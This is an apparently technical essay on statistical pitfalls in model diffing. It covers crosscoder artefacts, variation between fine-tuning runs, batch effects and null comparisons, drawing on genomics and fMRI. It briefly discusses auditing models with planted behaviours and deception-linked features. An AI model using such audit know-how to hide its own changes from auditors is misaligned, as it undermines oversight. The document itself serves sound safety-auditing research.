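Biologists made this mistake on a large scale. Single-cell sequencing measures the activity of thousands of genes in each of thousands of cells, but all the cells may come from a handful of people or animals. In *Confronting false discoveries in single-cell differential expression*, Squair, Gautier and colleagues (2021) tested 14 statistical methods for finding genes that respond to a disease or treatment. Almost 90 per cent of recent studies had used one of the 14. For reference, the researchers used 18 datasets in which a laboratory had measured the same kind of purified cells both singly and in bulk. The six methods that best matched the bulk results all pooled the cells from each donor before testing. Most methods that compared individual cells did poorly.

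To find out why, Squair and colleagues applied the same six methods to unpooled cells, and the advantage disappeared. It also disappeared when they pooled cells at random instead of by donor. Pooling therefore worked because it preserved the differences between donors. Without that information, the tests underestimated a gene's natural variation and attributed it to the treatment.

The researchers then tested for false discoveries directly by randomly dividing untreated samples into two groups and comparing them. In human blood cells, analyses that ignored which donor each cell came from falsely identified hundreds of genes as differing between the groups. Thirteen further datasets showed the same excess of false positives. The falsely identified genes were the ones that varied most between donors. In simulations, the number of false discoveries fell as donors were added and rose as cells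 were added.

Finally, they compared 19,237 cells from the spinal cords of injured and uninjured mice. Among cells that line blood vessels, a test on individual cells and a pooled test found only four genes in common. The test on individual cells found another 44, and the pooled test found another 12. The researchers checked 19 of the genes that only one test had found, using a separate technique that makes a gene's RNA visible in tissue. It confirmed five of the six genes from the pooled test and three of the 13 from the test on individual cells.

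Later comparisons also support pooling. *Benchmarking methods for detecting differential states between conditions* compared 18 methods and found many false positives among those that ignored donors. Murphy and Skene (2022), in *A balanced measure shows superior performance of pseudobulk methods*, found that pooling also outperformed mixed models, which estimate variation within and between donors separately. Practice has been slow to change, though. A 2026 study of Behçet's disease, *Redistribution of peripheral blood immune cell subsets and remodeling of intercellular communication*, still began by testing individual cells, but it acknowledged the pseudoreplication and added an analysis pooled by donor.

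In a scan of a language model, tokens correspond to cells. Documents correspond to donors when the question is about a checkpoint, and training runs correspond to donors when it is about a recipe. For a recipe question, everything measured in one fine-tuned model therefore comes from a single donor.

### Running the same text through both models

Those biologists could not observe the same cell both with and without the injury, but an auditor can run the same document through both models and subtract the results, which cancels any effect the document has on both models equally. If a feature's document averages have the same variance σ² in both models and a correlation r between them, the variance of the estimated change over D documents is 2σ²(1 − r)/D, compared with 2σ²/D when each model gets different documents. At a correlation of 0.95, pairing reduces the variance as much as using twenty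 times as many documents. Tokens within a document can still change together, so the auditor should also average the differences within each document.

Researchers commonly use paired designs. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes setting aside 100 examples per task and recording activations and SAE latents on them before training and again after every 400 training samples. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, measured a fine-tuned model's drift as its mean activations minus its parent's on a fixed set of text.

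Pairing is lost when each model generates its own text. With the two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for example, a feature for tables would be more active on the preview version's table-filled answers even if both models represented tables identically. To separate the two effects, the auditor can run each model on the other's text as well. Let A(m, t) be a feature's average activation in model m on text generated by model t. Then:

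A(after, after) − A(before, before) = [A(after, before) − A(before, before)] + [A(after, after) − A(after, before)]

The first bracket holds the text fixed and so measures the change in representation, while the second holds the model fixed and measures the effect of the changed output. An equally valid split uses A(before, after) as the intermediate step and can give different figures, so reporting both is best.

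Nadaf used fixed text to separate representation from output within a single model. The model processed the same response twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the response was byte-identical, differences in activation over its tokens could not come from the wording. Researchers can also isolate changed output by running one unchanged model on the text that both versions of a model generate, as Kempf and colleagues did with their autoencoder.

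Audits that use fixed text may miss changes that appear only in situations the model creates for itself. For example, a feature connected with deception might behave normally on web pages and differ only once the fine-tuned model has begun a deceptive answer. Running text generated by the fine-tuned model through both versions would include those situations and keep the comparison paired.

### How much fine-tuning runs differ

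Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, measured how much a model's internals differ between reruns of one training recipe. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on 900 examples of calling software functions, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the original weights. Four runs differed only in their seed. They then used a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model to record which features in layer 14 were active together with which features in layer 22 on 500 pieces of general text, and kept the 10,000 strongest pairs for each model. The distance between two models is the share of pairs on either list that are not on both.

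They repeated this with a larger model and with two other kinds of training: DPO, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning.

| Training | Distance between runs | Distance from base to run | Runs further from the base than any two runs from each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.061 | 5 of 5 |
| Supervised, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.022–0.026 | 0.044–0.045 | 4 of 4 |
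| DPO, 29 steps, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| GRPO, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

The first row includes a fifth run that the researchers had trained earlier. The distances in that row imply that about 70 per cent of the pairs that one supervised run added or dropped also changed in the same way in another run, while the other 30 per cent were specific to that run. All of these are real changes if the question is about the checkpoint, but attributing them all to the recipe would be wrong for nearly a third of them. For DPO the shared portion is about half, as it would be if the base model were just another run.

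The model's accuracy on the task rose by 36 percentage points after GRPO, so the training did change it. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the last row as a failure to detect a change rather than evidence that there was none. An effect confined to function calling might not appear in the text they used, because that text was general.

The DPO result also shows that hardware differences can distort such comparisons. In an earlier analysis, the number of DPO runs outside the range was 0, 2 and 4 after 12, 29 and 60 steps, which looked like an effect that grew with training. But the researchers had processed the base model and most of the runs on different types of GPU, which alone can shift the measure about as much as a change of seed. When they used one type of GPU for everything, the counts were 3, 1 and 3, and they withdrew the claim. Any minimum change should be larger than differences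 of this kind.

Individual features may be less stable than the overall pattern. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Nasermoghadasi in which 146 features passed a correction for multiple testing, but the strongest of them ranked first in only one of five runs with different seeds. It may still have ranked high in the other four. However, a correction for multiple testing doesn't account for variation that the p-values leave out.

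Summary scores can be much steadier. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) reports a score for how far fine-tuning shifted a model's representation of social groups. Over three seeds, the score's standard deviation was 0.003 on each of two datasets, with means of 0.291 and −0.051. Weights can differ greatly between runs even when the models' predictions change in similar ways. In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026), 15 LoRA runs produced weight updates that were almost perpendicular to one another, with a cosine of 0.026, but the resulting changes in predictions had a correlation of 0.934. An auditor who compared only the weights would conclude that the runs had little in common. The updates point in different directions whatever the models learn, because LoRA multiplies two matrices, one of which starts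 at random and barely changes during training.

The number of runs also limits how strong the evidence can be. Chen and colleagues prove that if the base model were interchangeable with k reruns, the chance that it would be the odd one out is at most 1/(k + 1), however large the measured difference. With four reruns, the lowest possible p-value is therefore 0.2, and reaching 0.05 takes 19. The researchers later trained 20, and all of them fell outside the range. Comparing two recipes takes fewer runs. With four runs of each and no overlap, p = 1/35, but with one run of each, p = 1.

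A scan of 100,000 features needs far smaller p-values than these. To keep the expected number of false reports at 0.05, each test would have to reach p = 0.0000005. A test that uses only the ordering of runs would need 13 runs of each recipe to reach that level. Methods that pool information about noise across features can work with fewer runs if their assumptions about the noise hold.

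## Checking whether the measuring method creates the differences

More documents and more training runs reduce the noise in a score, but they do not remove bias. A correction for multiple testing does not remove it either, because the correction assumes that the scores of unchanged features centre on zero. If the measuring method shifts some of those scores away from zero, the p-values are already wrong when the correction is applied.

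Suppose the method in the invented scan adds 6 to the z-scores of 1 per cent of the unchanged features, or 995 features. The auditor requires p < 0.0000005, a z-score above about 5.03, which should let through only 0.05 features by chance. About 830 of the distorted features pass, along with only 76 of the 500 real changes, so 92 per cent of the list is false. The auditor then repeats the scan on fresh text with the same dictionary and keeps the features that pass both times. About 694 distorted features and 12 real changes remain, so 98 per cent of the list is now false. The repeat raised the false share because the bias was larger than a typical real change and was just as large on the new text.

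### How a penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive

The best-documented case in model diffing concerns crosscoders. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They trained a crosscoder with 73,728 latents on activations from the middle of the network. Its penalty, known as an L1 penalty, multiplies each latent's activation by the summed lengths of its two decoder directions, as in the original crosscoder. They then scored each latent with a variant of the relative decoder norm:

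Δ = ½ × (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

Δ is 0.5 when the two directions are equally long and 1 when the base direction has zero length. Minder and colleagues counted a latent as chat-only if Δ was at least 0.9, which allows the base direction to be up to a fifth as long as the chat direction. (Mishra-Sharma and colleagues apply a stricter cut-off of 0.95 to the version with the summed lengths, which allows about a nineteenth.) Minder and colleagues found 3,176 chat-only latents. The L1 penalty can produce such latents in two ways even when both models have the concept, so a chat-only latent does not necessarily represent a concept that chat training added.

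Minder and colleagues call one of these complete shrinkage, which has nothing to do with the statistical shrinkage of noisy estimates. A simplified case with a single latent shows how it works. Let c be the length of the vector that a concept adds to one model's activations, and let s be the length that the crosscoder puts back, meaning the latent's activation times the length of its direction for that model. With the squared-error loss that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues give, training minimises this sum for each model:

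(c − s)² + λs

Here λ is the strength of the penalty. The minimum is at s = c − λ/2, or at s = 0 if c is smaller than λ/2. For example, if λ = 4 and a concept has length 6 in the chat model and 1.5 in the base model, the crosscoder reconstructs a length of 4 for the chat model and 0 for the base model, so Δ is 1 and the latent counts as chat-only. But the concept is present in the base model at a quarter of its strength in the chat model, and the true lengths would give Δ = 0.875, which is below the cut-off. The missing 1.5 becomes part of the base model's reconstruction error.

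In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared concept between two latents, one holding only the base direction and the other only the chat direction. If both have activation α, they give the same reconstruction as a single shared latent with activation α, and the sparsity penalty is the same, α(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖). The split can even use fewer latents. If the concept occurs in partly different contexts in the two models, an accurate description takes three latents, one for the common contexts and one for each model's own, while the split takes only two.

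Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent pointed in almost the same direction (cosine above 0.9). In 60 per cent of the pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts, so some reflect a real difference in when the models use a concept. But the 109 pairs amount to only about 3 per cent of the 3,176 chat-only latents. If decoupling affected many more of these latents, the base model's version of the concept must usually have been spread over several other latents.

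A length can shrink to exactly zero because the penalty adds the two lengths separately. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that no exclusive features appear when the penalty uses one joint length for both directions, √(‖d_base‖² + ‖d_chat‖²). They state this in one sentence and give no data, but the example above shows why it is plausible. With a joint length, training shortens both contributions by the same factor, to about 4.1 and 1.0, so their ratio doesn't change. An auditor could therefore go from thousands of exclusive features to none by changing one term in the loss, with the same two models and text.

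Finding no exclusive concepts doesn't prove that none exist, either. In the simplified case, a concept wholly absent from the base model would still get a base direction of zero length under the joint penalty. Perhaps very few concepts are wholly absent, or other features that tend to occur with the concept always give the base direction something to fit.

### Testing each latent against the other model

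Shi and colleagues point out that Anthropic's crosscoder reports do not estimate what fraction of the exclusive latents came from the training objective. Minder and colleagues developed a test, Latent Scaling, that supplies such an estimate for Gemma. It takes a latent's chat direction d and its activation f(xᵢ) on each token, and finds the multiplier β that best fits a set of target vectors yᵢ:

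β = argmin Σ ‖β f(xᵢ) d − yᵢ‖² = Σ f(xᵢ)(yᵢ · d) / (‖d‖² Σ f(xᵢ)²)

The researchers calculate β once with targets from the base model and once with targets from the chat model, then take the ratio ν = β_base / β_chat. A value near 0 means that the base model has almost nothing along this direction when the latent fires, and a value near 1 means that the concept is equally present in both models. A value of 0.3 is ambiguous because the base model might have the concept every time at 30 per cent of the strength, or at full strength 30 per cent of the time.

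Two choices of target separate the two artefacts:

- **Error ratio (νᵉ).** The target is what remains of the activations after subtracting everything the other latents rebuild. Complete shrinkage leaves the concept in the base model's remainder, which raises the ratio. In the example with lengths 6 and 1.5, it is 0.25.
- **Reconstruction ratio (νʳ).** The target is the crosscoder's own reconstruction. After decoupling, the base model's reconstruction contains the concept because other latents supplied it. A perfectly matched pair gives a ratio of 1.

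Minder and colleagues accept a latent as truly chat-specific if νᵉ is below 0.2 and νʳ is below 0.5. Most of the 3,176 latents failed this test. Even under a more lenient rule, which counts a latent as false only if the ratio exceeds 0.6, 2,132 of them (67 per cent) were false.

The researchers then trained a second crosscoder with BatchTopK, a method that limits how many latents are active instead of penalising their size. For a batch of n tokens, it keeps the n × k largest activations, weighted by the summed lengths of the two directions, and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK doesn't push short base directions to zero, so complete shrinkage should be rarer. It also discourages decoupling, because a split concept uses two of the limited number of active latents where a shared latent would use one. They repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models, counting latents with Δ of at least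 0.9 and applying the lenient rule.

| Change between the two models | L1: exclusive to later model | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive to later model | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat training, Gemma 2 2B | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Chat training, Llama 3.1 8B | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Chat training, Llama 3.2 1B | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Medical training, Gemma 2 2B | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
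| Reinforcement learning on reasoning, Qwen 1.5B | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

The L1 crosscoder did worst on the two narrower kinds of training. When training really changes fewer features, artefacts make up a larger share of the list, and the same is true of false discoveries caused by chance.

BatchTopK produced no false positives on those two pairs because it reported no differences at all. Its dictionaries contained 158 latents in the medical comparison and 22 in the reasoning comparison for which both ratios were below 0.6, so the cut-off on Δ probably missed some real changes.

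The number of genuine chat latents also depends heavily on the cut-off for the ratios. In the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, both ratios were below 0.2 for 13 latents, below 0.4 for 201, below 0.6 for 982 and below 0.8 for 2,970. With BatchTopK, the counts were 301, 979, 2,035 and 3,269. BatchTopK had more at every cut-off, so the comparison between the methods is more reliable than any particular count.

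Latent Scaling can also miss a concept that the base model has. It measures the concept along the chat model's direction, so a base model that represented it along another direction would get a low ratio. Minder and colleagues say that they cannot distinguish a newly learned latent from an old one that has begun to fire in different contexts. So a "chat-specific" latent isn't necessarily a new concept that the model learned in chat training.

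### Does the score pick out latents that matter?

Minder and colleagues also checked the scores without using Latent Scaling. They took the base model's activations, added the chat model's version of some chosen latents, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured how much the next-token predictions differed from those of the unmodified chat model, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They used 512 conversations and looked separately at the second to tenth tokens of each reply, because base and chat models differ most there.

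The researchers took the 3,176 latents with the highest Δ from the BatchTopK crosscoder and divided them into halves. Over the nine early tokens, the top half reduced the divergence by 50 per cent and the bottom half by 6 per cent. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half of the chat-only latents did about the same as the bottom half or worse. But when they ranked the same L1 latents by Latent Scaling, the top half did nearly as well as BatchTopK's top half.

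Using all the latents reduced the divergence by 78 per cent with either crosscoder. The L1 dictionary therefore held as much information about the difference between the models as the BatchTopK one, and the problem was the score used to find it. An auditor with an L1 crosscoder can still use it after rescoring the latents. The result supports ranking BatchTopK latents by Δ more than it supports the cut-off of 0.9, which only 134 of the 3,176 latents reached.

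Over full replies, the part of the activations that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct reduced the divergence slightly more than the part they reconstructed. Even a perfect score for every latent would therefore account for only some of the difference between the two models.

### Reserving space for differences

A crosscoder can also hide real differences. Each feature takes up one place in the dictionary, but a shared feature reduces the reconstruction error in two models and an exclusive feature in only one. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to several unrelated things. They reproduced the gap in artificial data with 700 known features and a dictionary of 1,024, but it disappeared with 450 known features and a dictionary of 4,096. They attribute the gap to a shortage of space, which leads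 the crosscoder to include an exclusive feature only if it covers a lot of text. A feature that fired on one rare trigger phrase would presumably be among the first left out.

BatchTopK also favors shared latents. It selects a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model over an exclusive one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. Minder and colleagues tried choosing the active latents separately for each model, which removes this preference. They got more chat-only latents, but the additional ones showed decoupling, and the number of truly chat-specific latents did not rise.

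In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) instead reserve part of the dictionary for each model. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder reconstructs model A's activations from A's own features and a shared set, and model B's from B's own features and the same shared set. To compare Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, they used 131,072 features and reserved 5 per cent, about 6,550, for each model. Every reserved feature has a decoder vector of exactly zero length in the other model. The relative decoder norm therefore measures nothing here, because they fixed in advance which dictionary slots would be exclusive and how many. Two identical models would be given the same reserved slots, which is one reason to run the method on such a pair as a null comparison.

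Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the design on artificial data with known answers. They created 2,048 concepts as random directions in 256 dimensions and made 102 of them exclusive, half to each model. Each activation vector was a sum of a few active concepts, and they randomly transformed model B's directions to imitate a different architecture. They counted a concept as recovered if a feature's direction had a cosine above 0.8 with the concept's direction. The new design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary was smaller than the number of concepts. It also usually had a higher "false positive rate", which is a share of the features labelled exclusive and so corresponds to the false discovery proportion.

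The researchers argue that this is a good trade for safety audits, because missing a dangerous feature is worse than investigating a harmless one. Whether they are right depends on how many features the auditor can investigate. Suppose, with invented figures, that one method finds 40 of the 102 exclusive concepts and adds 10 false ones, while another finds 70 and adds 140. An auditor who can check everything finds 40 with the first method and 70 with the second. With time for only 50 checks in random order, the auditor finds all 40 with the first method and about 17 with the second. The second method finds more only if the auditor can make more than about 120 checks.

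The argument also requires a follow-up that removes the false entries. A feature that matches no concept is fairly easy to discard, because nobody can describe what it responds to. A concept that both models share but that is mislabeled as a difference is harder to discard, because the concept is real and will pass a steering test.

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a separate linear map between the two models' activations to translate each feature from one model to the other. They steered each model with its version of the feature, and Claude rated how similar the effects were. Features with completely different effects got the top exclusivity score of 5. Reserved features scored 5 more often than the features with the most extreme norms in a standard crosscoder. But one of the researchers' examples of a highly exclusive feature made Llama talk about floating islands, while its translation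 made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". It is hard to believe that Qwen has no representation of floating islands. A poor translation would also produce a high score, and the researchers acknowledge that the score depends on the quality of the map.

The trade-off therefore makes sense for a shortlist that someone will check quickly and reliably, which is how Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method. They also say it can work poorly for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, which is a problem for audits of training. In preliminary experiments, they got "mirror features", near-copies of the same feature on both sides of the comparison. The artificial data imitated two different architectures, so the results from it may not carry over to comparing a model before and after training.

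Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, designed a crosscoder for that comparison. They added a loss term that rewards predicting the difference between the two models' activations, and let only the non-shared latents, which make up 80 per cent of the dictionary, contribute to the prediction. They tested it on ten models with planted behaviours, examined the three latents with the most extreme norms in each, and found latents that could steer the planted behaviour in every case. This is good evidence that the method is sensitive, but training had changed something in all ten models, so the results do not show how many differences it would report if training had changed nothing.

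### Batch effects

Geneticists call a related problem batch effects. Samples that a laboratory processes together tend to resemble one another for non-biological reasons, such as sharing the same chemicals, equipment or technician. Spielman, Bastone and colleagues reported in *Common genetic variants account for differences in gene expression among ethnic groups* (2007) that 1,097 of 4,197 genes differed in activity between people of European and Asian descent. Akey, Biswas and colleagues replied in *On the design and analysis of gene expression studies in human populations* (2007) that the laboratory had processed nearly all the European samples in earlier years than the Asian ones. Any gene whose readings drifted from year to year would therefore appear to differ between the populations. Some of the differences may have been real, but date and ancestry were so closely aligned that nobody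 could tell which from the measurements alone.

The usual precaution is to include samples from both groups in every batch. A model auditor can do better by running both checkpoints on the same text with the same code and hardware. The models themselves can still introduce several differences.

Differences caused by the chat template are the hardest to remove. Chat models receive text with special markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and a base model may have had little or no training on them. In the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma, 40 per cent of the chat-only latents fired mainly on these markers. The auditor cannot make the base model equally familiar with the markers without training it. It is better to score features with and without the markers and report both scores than to discard the markers, because activations at the markers can account for much of the difference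 between the models' predictions. When Minder and colleagues gave the base activations the chat model's values at the markers alone, the predictions came at least as close to the chat model's as they did with the best half of the latents.

A difference in activation scale between the two models can shift every score. If a chat model's activations are 20 per cent longer throughout, a feature that both models use in the same way gets a Δ of 0.58 instead of 0.5. Minder and colleagues saw a shift of this kind in Gemma. Jiralerspong and Bricken rescaled the activations of their two models to a common median length. They also left out any vector more than twice as long as the median for its batch, because Qwen produced some that were ten times as long, especially at the first token. Rescaling also removes any real change in overall scale, so the auditor should report the scaling factor.

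Storing or running the two models in different numerical formats can create differences that training did not cause. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 rounds each number by up to 0.4 per cent, and more compressed formats round more coarsely. These errors pass through every later layer and may not average out to zero for a given feature. A mismatch in precision could therefore mislead an auditor, just as the mismatched GPUs misled Chen and colleagues.

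Tokenisation seldom causes problems when comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version, apart from added markers. With two unrelated models, one may treat "1989" as a single token while the other splits it into "198" and "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken extend the shorter piece until the text matches, then compare the activations at the last token of each piece. This worked for over 99 per cent of 1,000 texts in both pairs of models they tested. The failures were mostly chat texts with unusual characters, such as emoji or curly quotation marks, so the missing texts were not a random sample.

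Finally, the auditor may have a dictionary trained on only one of the models, like the one Wang and colleagues used for GPT-4o. If fine-tuning creates a direction that the dictionary lacks, no latent can represent it properly. Part of it ends up in the reconstruction error, and the rest changes the activations of latents whose directions overlap with it. The scan then reports those latents and misses the new direction. The risk is greater after long training than after brief fine-tuning like that of Wang and colleagues.

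### Checks to run before computing p-values

If one of these checks fails, the auditor should change the dictionary, the score or the set-up, not the threshold.

1. Confirm that both models receive identical tokens and run with the same code, precision and type of hardware. If that is impossible, run one of the models in both set-ups and record how far the scores move.
2. Compare the typical length of the two models' activations, rescale if necessary, and look for extreme vectors, starting with the first token.
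3. Measure the dictionary's reconstruction error separately for each model. A much larger error after training suggests that the dictionary is missing something new.
4. Read the loss function. Find out whether the penalty combines the decoder lengths jointly or separately, and whether anyone fixed the number of exclusive features in advance.
5. Calculate the error ratio and the reconstruction ratio for every latent that looks exclusive, and for a sample of shared latents. If the two groups overlap, the score does not separate them.
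6. Search for pairs of latents, one exclusive to each model, that point in nearly the same direction. Examine each pair as one concept that may have changed context.
7. Score the features again without the template markers, and again with a dictionary trained under a different sparsity rule. Note which features appear under only one of the settings, because the setting may have produced them.

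## Building a null comparison

The checks above find only the faults that an auditor thinks to look for, but a null comparison can reveal others. The auditor repeats the whole scan, with the same text, dictionary training, scores and threshold, on a pair of models that lack the change of interest, and counts the reported features. In the invented scan, such a pair would yield about 5,000 features at p < 0.05. The pair under study yielded 5,465, so the auditor can estimate that about 91 per cent of them are false discoveries, without knowing which ones.

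Several kinds of comparison can serve as a null, each suited to a different question. The table lists them roughly from easiest to hardest for a scan to pass.

| Null comparison | Question it answers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of one model | Does the method report differences when there are none? | Sampling noise and all effects of training |
| Two random halves of the same text | Do the standard errors match the real variation between documents? | Bias that affects every document equally |
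| Model labels shuffled within each document | Is the change more consistent across documents than chance would make it? | Bias, and the effects of ordinary training |
| A network with random weights | Would an untrained network give the same result? | Which round of training was responsible |
| A benign fine-tune of matched size | Would any fine-tuning of this size do the same? | The topic and format of the suspect data |
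| A rerun of the recipe without the suspect data | Did the suspect data cause the change? | Whether the change is harmful |

### Two identical models

Kassem and colleagues built their Delta-Crosscoder to find small differences between models, so they worried that it might produce false ones. To test this, they trained it on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative decoder norms of the non-shared latents all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and none of these latents passed the steering checks they used elsewhere.

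This shows that the method doesn't find differences where none exist, but identical copies are too easy a null. Given the same text, both copies produce the same activations, so the difference that the extra loss term trains the latents to predict is zero on every token. The two decoders therefore have identical targets, and the range from 0.492 to 0.506 measures only how closely the trained decoders match. Any real fine-tuning, however harmless, shifts nearly every feature a little, and this null includes none of those shifts.

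The difference between the null and a real result is also fairly small. At the edge of the null range, one decoder direction is about 3 per cent longer than the other. When Kassem and colleagues trained the crosscoder on models with planted behaviours, but without the fine-tuning data, they reported a value of 52.5 for the most extreme latent. This presumably means 0.525, which would make one direction about 11 per cent longer than the other. That is clearly outside the null range, but a harmless fine-tune might also produce a difference of 5 or 10 per cent, and a test on identical copies cannot show whether it does.

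The paper also gives "method-level" false-positive rates of 0 per cent for Delta-Crosscoder, 40 per cent for one rival and 60 per cent for two others. Kassem and colleagues counted a false positive whenever a method found no latent that could steer a model's planted behaviour. Most people would call that a false negative, because the behaviour was present and the method missed it.

Their closest evidence on false positives in the usual sense is less favourable. Of the three latents they examined in each model, usually only the top one affected the behaviour. The other two may be false discoveries, or they may have changed during training without affecting the behaviour, and the test can't distinguish between these possibilities.

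### Splitting real data at random

Splitting the documents into random halves adds sampling noise to the null comparison. In the simplest version, the auditor runs one model on all the text, randomly divides the documents into two groups, and scores each feature as if the groups came from different models. In a paired scan, the auditor can instead calculate each document's change from before to after training, then compare the average change in one half with that in the other. A real change affects both halves equally and cancels out, so the remaining difference shows how much the average depends on the choice of documents.

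Geneticists have tested their software this way. *A comparison of methods for differential expression analysis of RNA-seq data* reports a test that divided mice of a single strain into two arbitrary groups of five, in five different ways. No gene should have differed between the groups, but most of the methods tested reported differences in at least one division.

The best-known test on real null data comes from brain imaging. Functional MRI (fMRI) records a signal related to blood flow at many thousands of points in the brain while people perform a task. Developers had mostly tested the software that analyses these recordings on simulated data. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015), in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, instead used scans of 396 healthy people at rest. They pretended that these people had performed a task at set times. They then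 drew random groups of 20 or 40 and looked for brain activity linked to the pretend task or for differences between groups. They ran 1.92 million analyses with the three most common software packages. All the analyses corrected for multiple testing at a family-wise error rate of 5 per cent, so at most 5 per cent of them should have produced a positive result.

Tests of individual voxels met that standard, but tests of clusters often did not. In a cluster test, the software keeps the voxels that pass a first threshold, then tests whether any group of adjacent remaining voxels is larger than expected by chance. With a first threshold of p = 0.01, up to 60 per cent of analyses produced a false cluster. The published version, *Cluster failure* (2016), extended the work to 3 million analyses. It gives false-positive rates of up to 70 per cent in its opening, which is quoted in the blog post *fMRI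 clusterf* (2016).

The software corrected for multiple testing, but its formula for the chance of a large cluster wrongly assumed that the similarity between voxels falls with distance along a bell-shaped curve. In the real scans, the similarity fell more slowly at long distances, so large clusters arose by chance more often than the formula predicted. A permutation test, which reshuffles the data instead of assuming a particular curve, kept the error rate at about 5 per cent when comparing two groups.

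Eklund and colleagues also tested the common informal rule of accepting any cluster of at least 10 voxels that each had p < 0.001. With four of the five software tools they tried, this rule gave a 50 to 90 per cent chance of at least one false cluster. Like the round-number cut-offs in published model-diffing scans, the rule had no known error rate until somebody ran it on null data.

Critics disputed how much the finding mattered. *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* argues that cluster tests fail only with a low first threshold, and that this was already well known. Others objected that the pretend tasks were unrealistic. In *Cluster failure revisited*, Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018) tried two more realistic designs and found that the error rates did not fall. They did narrow their claim about the consequences, from questioning the validity of some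 40,000 studies in 2016 to estimating that at least 10 per cent of 23,000 studies had used the most problematic threshold.

### Shuffling the labels

A researcher can also shuffle the group labels on the samples from the two groups of interest, rather than dividing one group. Li, Ge and colleagues (2022) did this in *Exaggerated false positives by popular differential expression methods*, using 51 tumour samples from before an immunotherapy treatment and 58 from during it. They tested DESeq2 and edgeR, the two most popular programs for finding genes whose activity differs between groups. With the real labels and a target FDR of 5 per cent, DESeq2 found 144 genes and edgeR found 319, but only 36 were on both lists.

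The researchers then shuffled the labels 1,000 times and ran both programs on each shuffled dataset. In 85 per cent of the shuffled datasets, DESeq2 reported more genes than it had from the real data, and edgeR did so in 79 per cent. Of the 319 genes that edgeR had reported from the real data, it also reported 194 in at least half of the shuffled datasets. Genes with larger estimated changes were more likely to be reported from shuffled data, so selecting the genes with the largest changes would have increased the proportion of false positives. Many of the spurious genes were related to the immune system, and a reader could easily have mistaken them for effects of the treatment.

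Li and colleagues traced the problem to outliers. DESeq2 and edgeR assume that a gene's readings follow a particular distribution, and a few samples had values too extreme to fit it. A rank-based test, which ignores how extreme a value is, did better, but researchers still disagree about whether it is the best remedy. *Neglecting the impact of normalization in semi-synthetic RNA-seq data simulations* shares the concern about the two programs but argues that Li and colleagues did not use null data in a later comparison, where they planted known differences. Li's team replied in *Response to "Neglecting normalization impact in semi-synthetic RNA-seq data simulation"* that the objection does not affect the shuffling result. Yang, Zhang and Chen (2024) found in *Winsorization greatly reduces false positives by popular differential expression methods* that replacing extreme values with less extreme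 ones before the analysis substantially lowers both programs' error rates.

Dictionary features probably have the same weakness, since many of them are inactive on most documents and very active on a few. An auditor with paired data can check for it by shuffling the labels within each document. For each document, the auditor tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the "before" and "after" measurements. A swap reverses the sign of the change in every feature together, which preserves the tendency of related features to change together.

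This procedure assumes that, if training has no effect, a document's change of any given size is equally likely to be positive or negative. Eklund and colleagues found that the equivalent test in brain imaging produced too many false positives on some resting scans. They attributed these to artefacts, including physiological noise, that pushed the signal in a similar direction in many people. A test that reverses signs at random counts such a consistent push as a real effect. The test gave the correct error rate on all their datasets only after they had cleaned the scans with artefact-removal software and tested for changes in both directions. A mismatch in numerical precision could cause the same problem in a model scan.

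### Comparing with a random network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on a network with random weights and using the result as the null. In a demonstration on a random version of BERT, the researchers found correlations with film-review sentiment, uncorrected for multiple testing. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a layer's activations as input, and it predicted sentiment better than chance. A random network scrambles its input but does not destroy the information in it, so a probe can recover some of the sentiment expressed in the words.

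A formal test used 1,000 review sentences to train probes on the trained BERT and on 100 versions with random weights. Every layer of the trained network beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was significantly better than the random networks. When the probes predicted parts of speech instead, only the middle layers did better than the random networks. A third experiment used Pythia-160m, another small language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of named places. The model's input embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation, and about 38 per cent after passing through randomised layers. The final trained layers exceeded the random ones by about 25 standard deviations, so comparing against random networks does not rule out every result.

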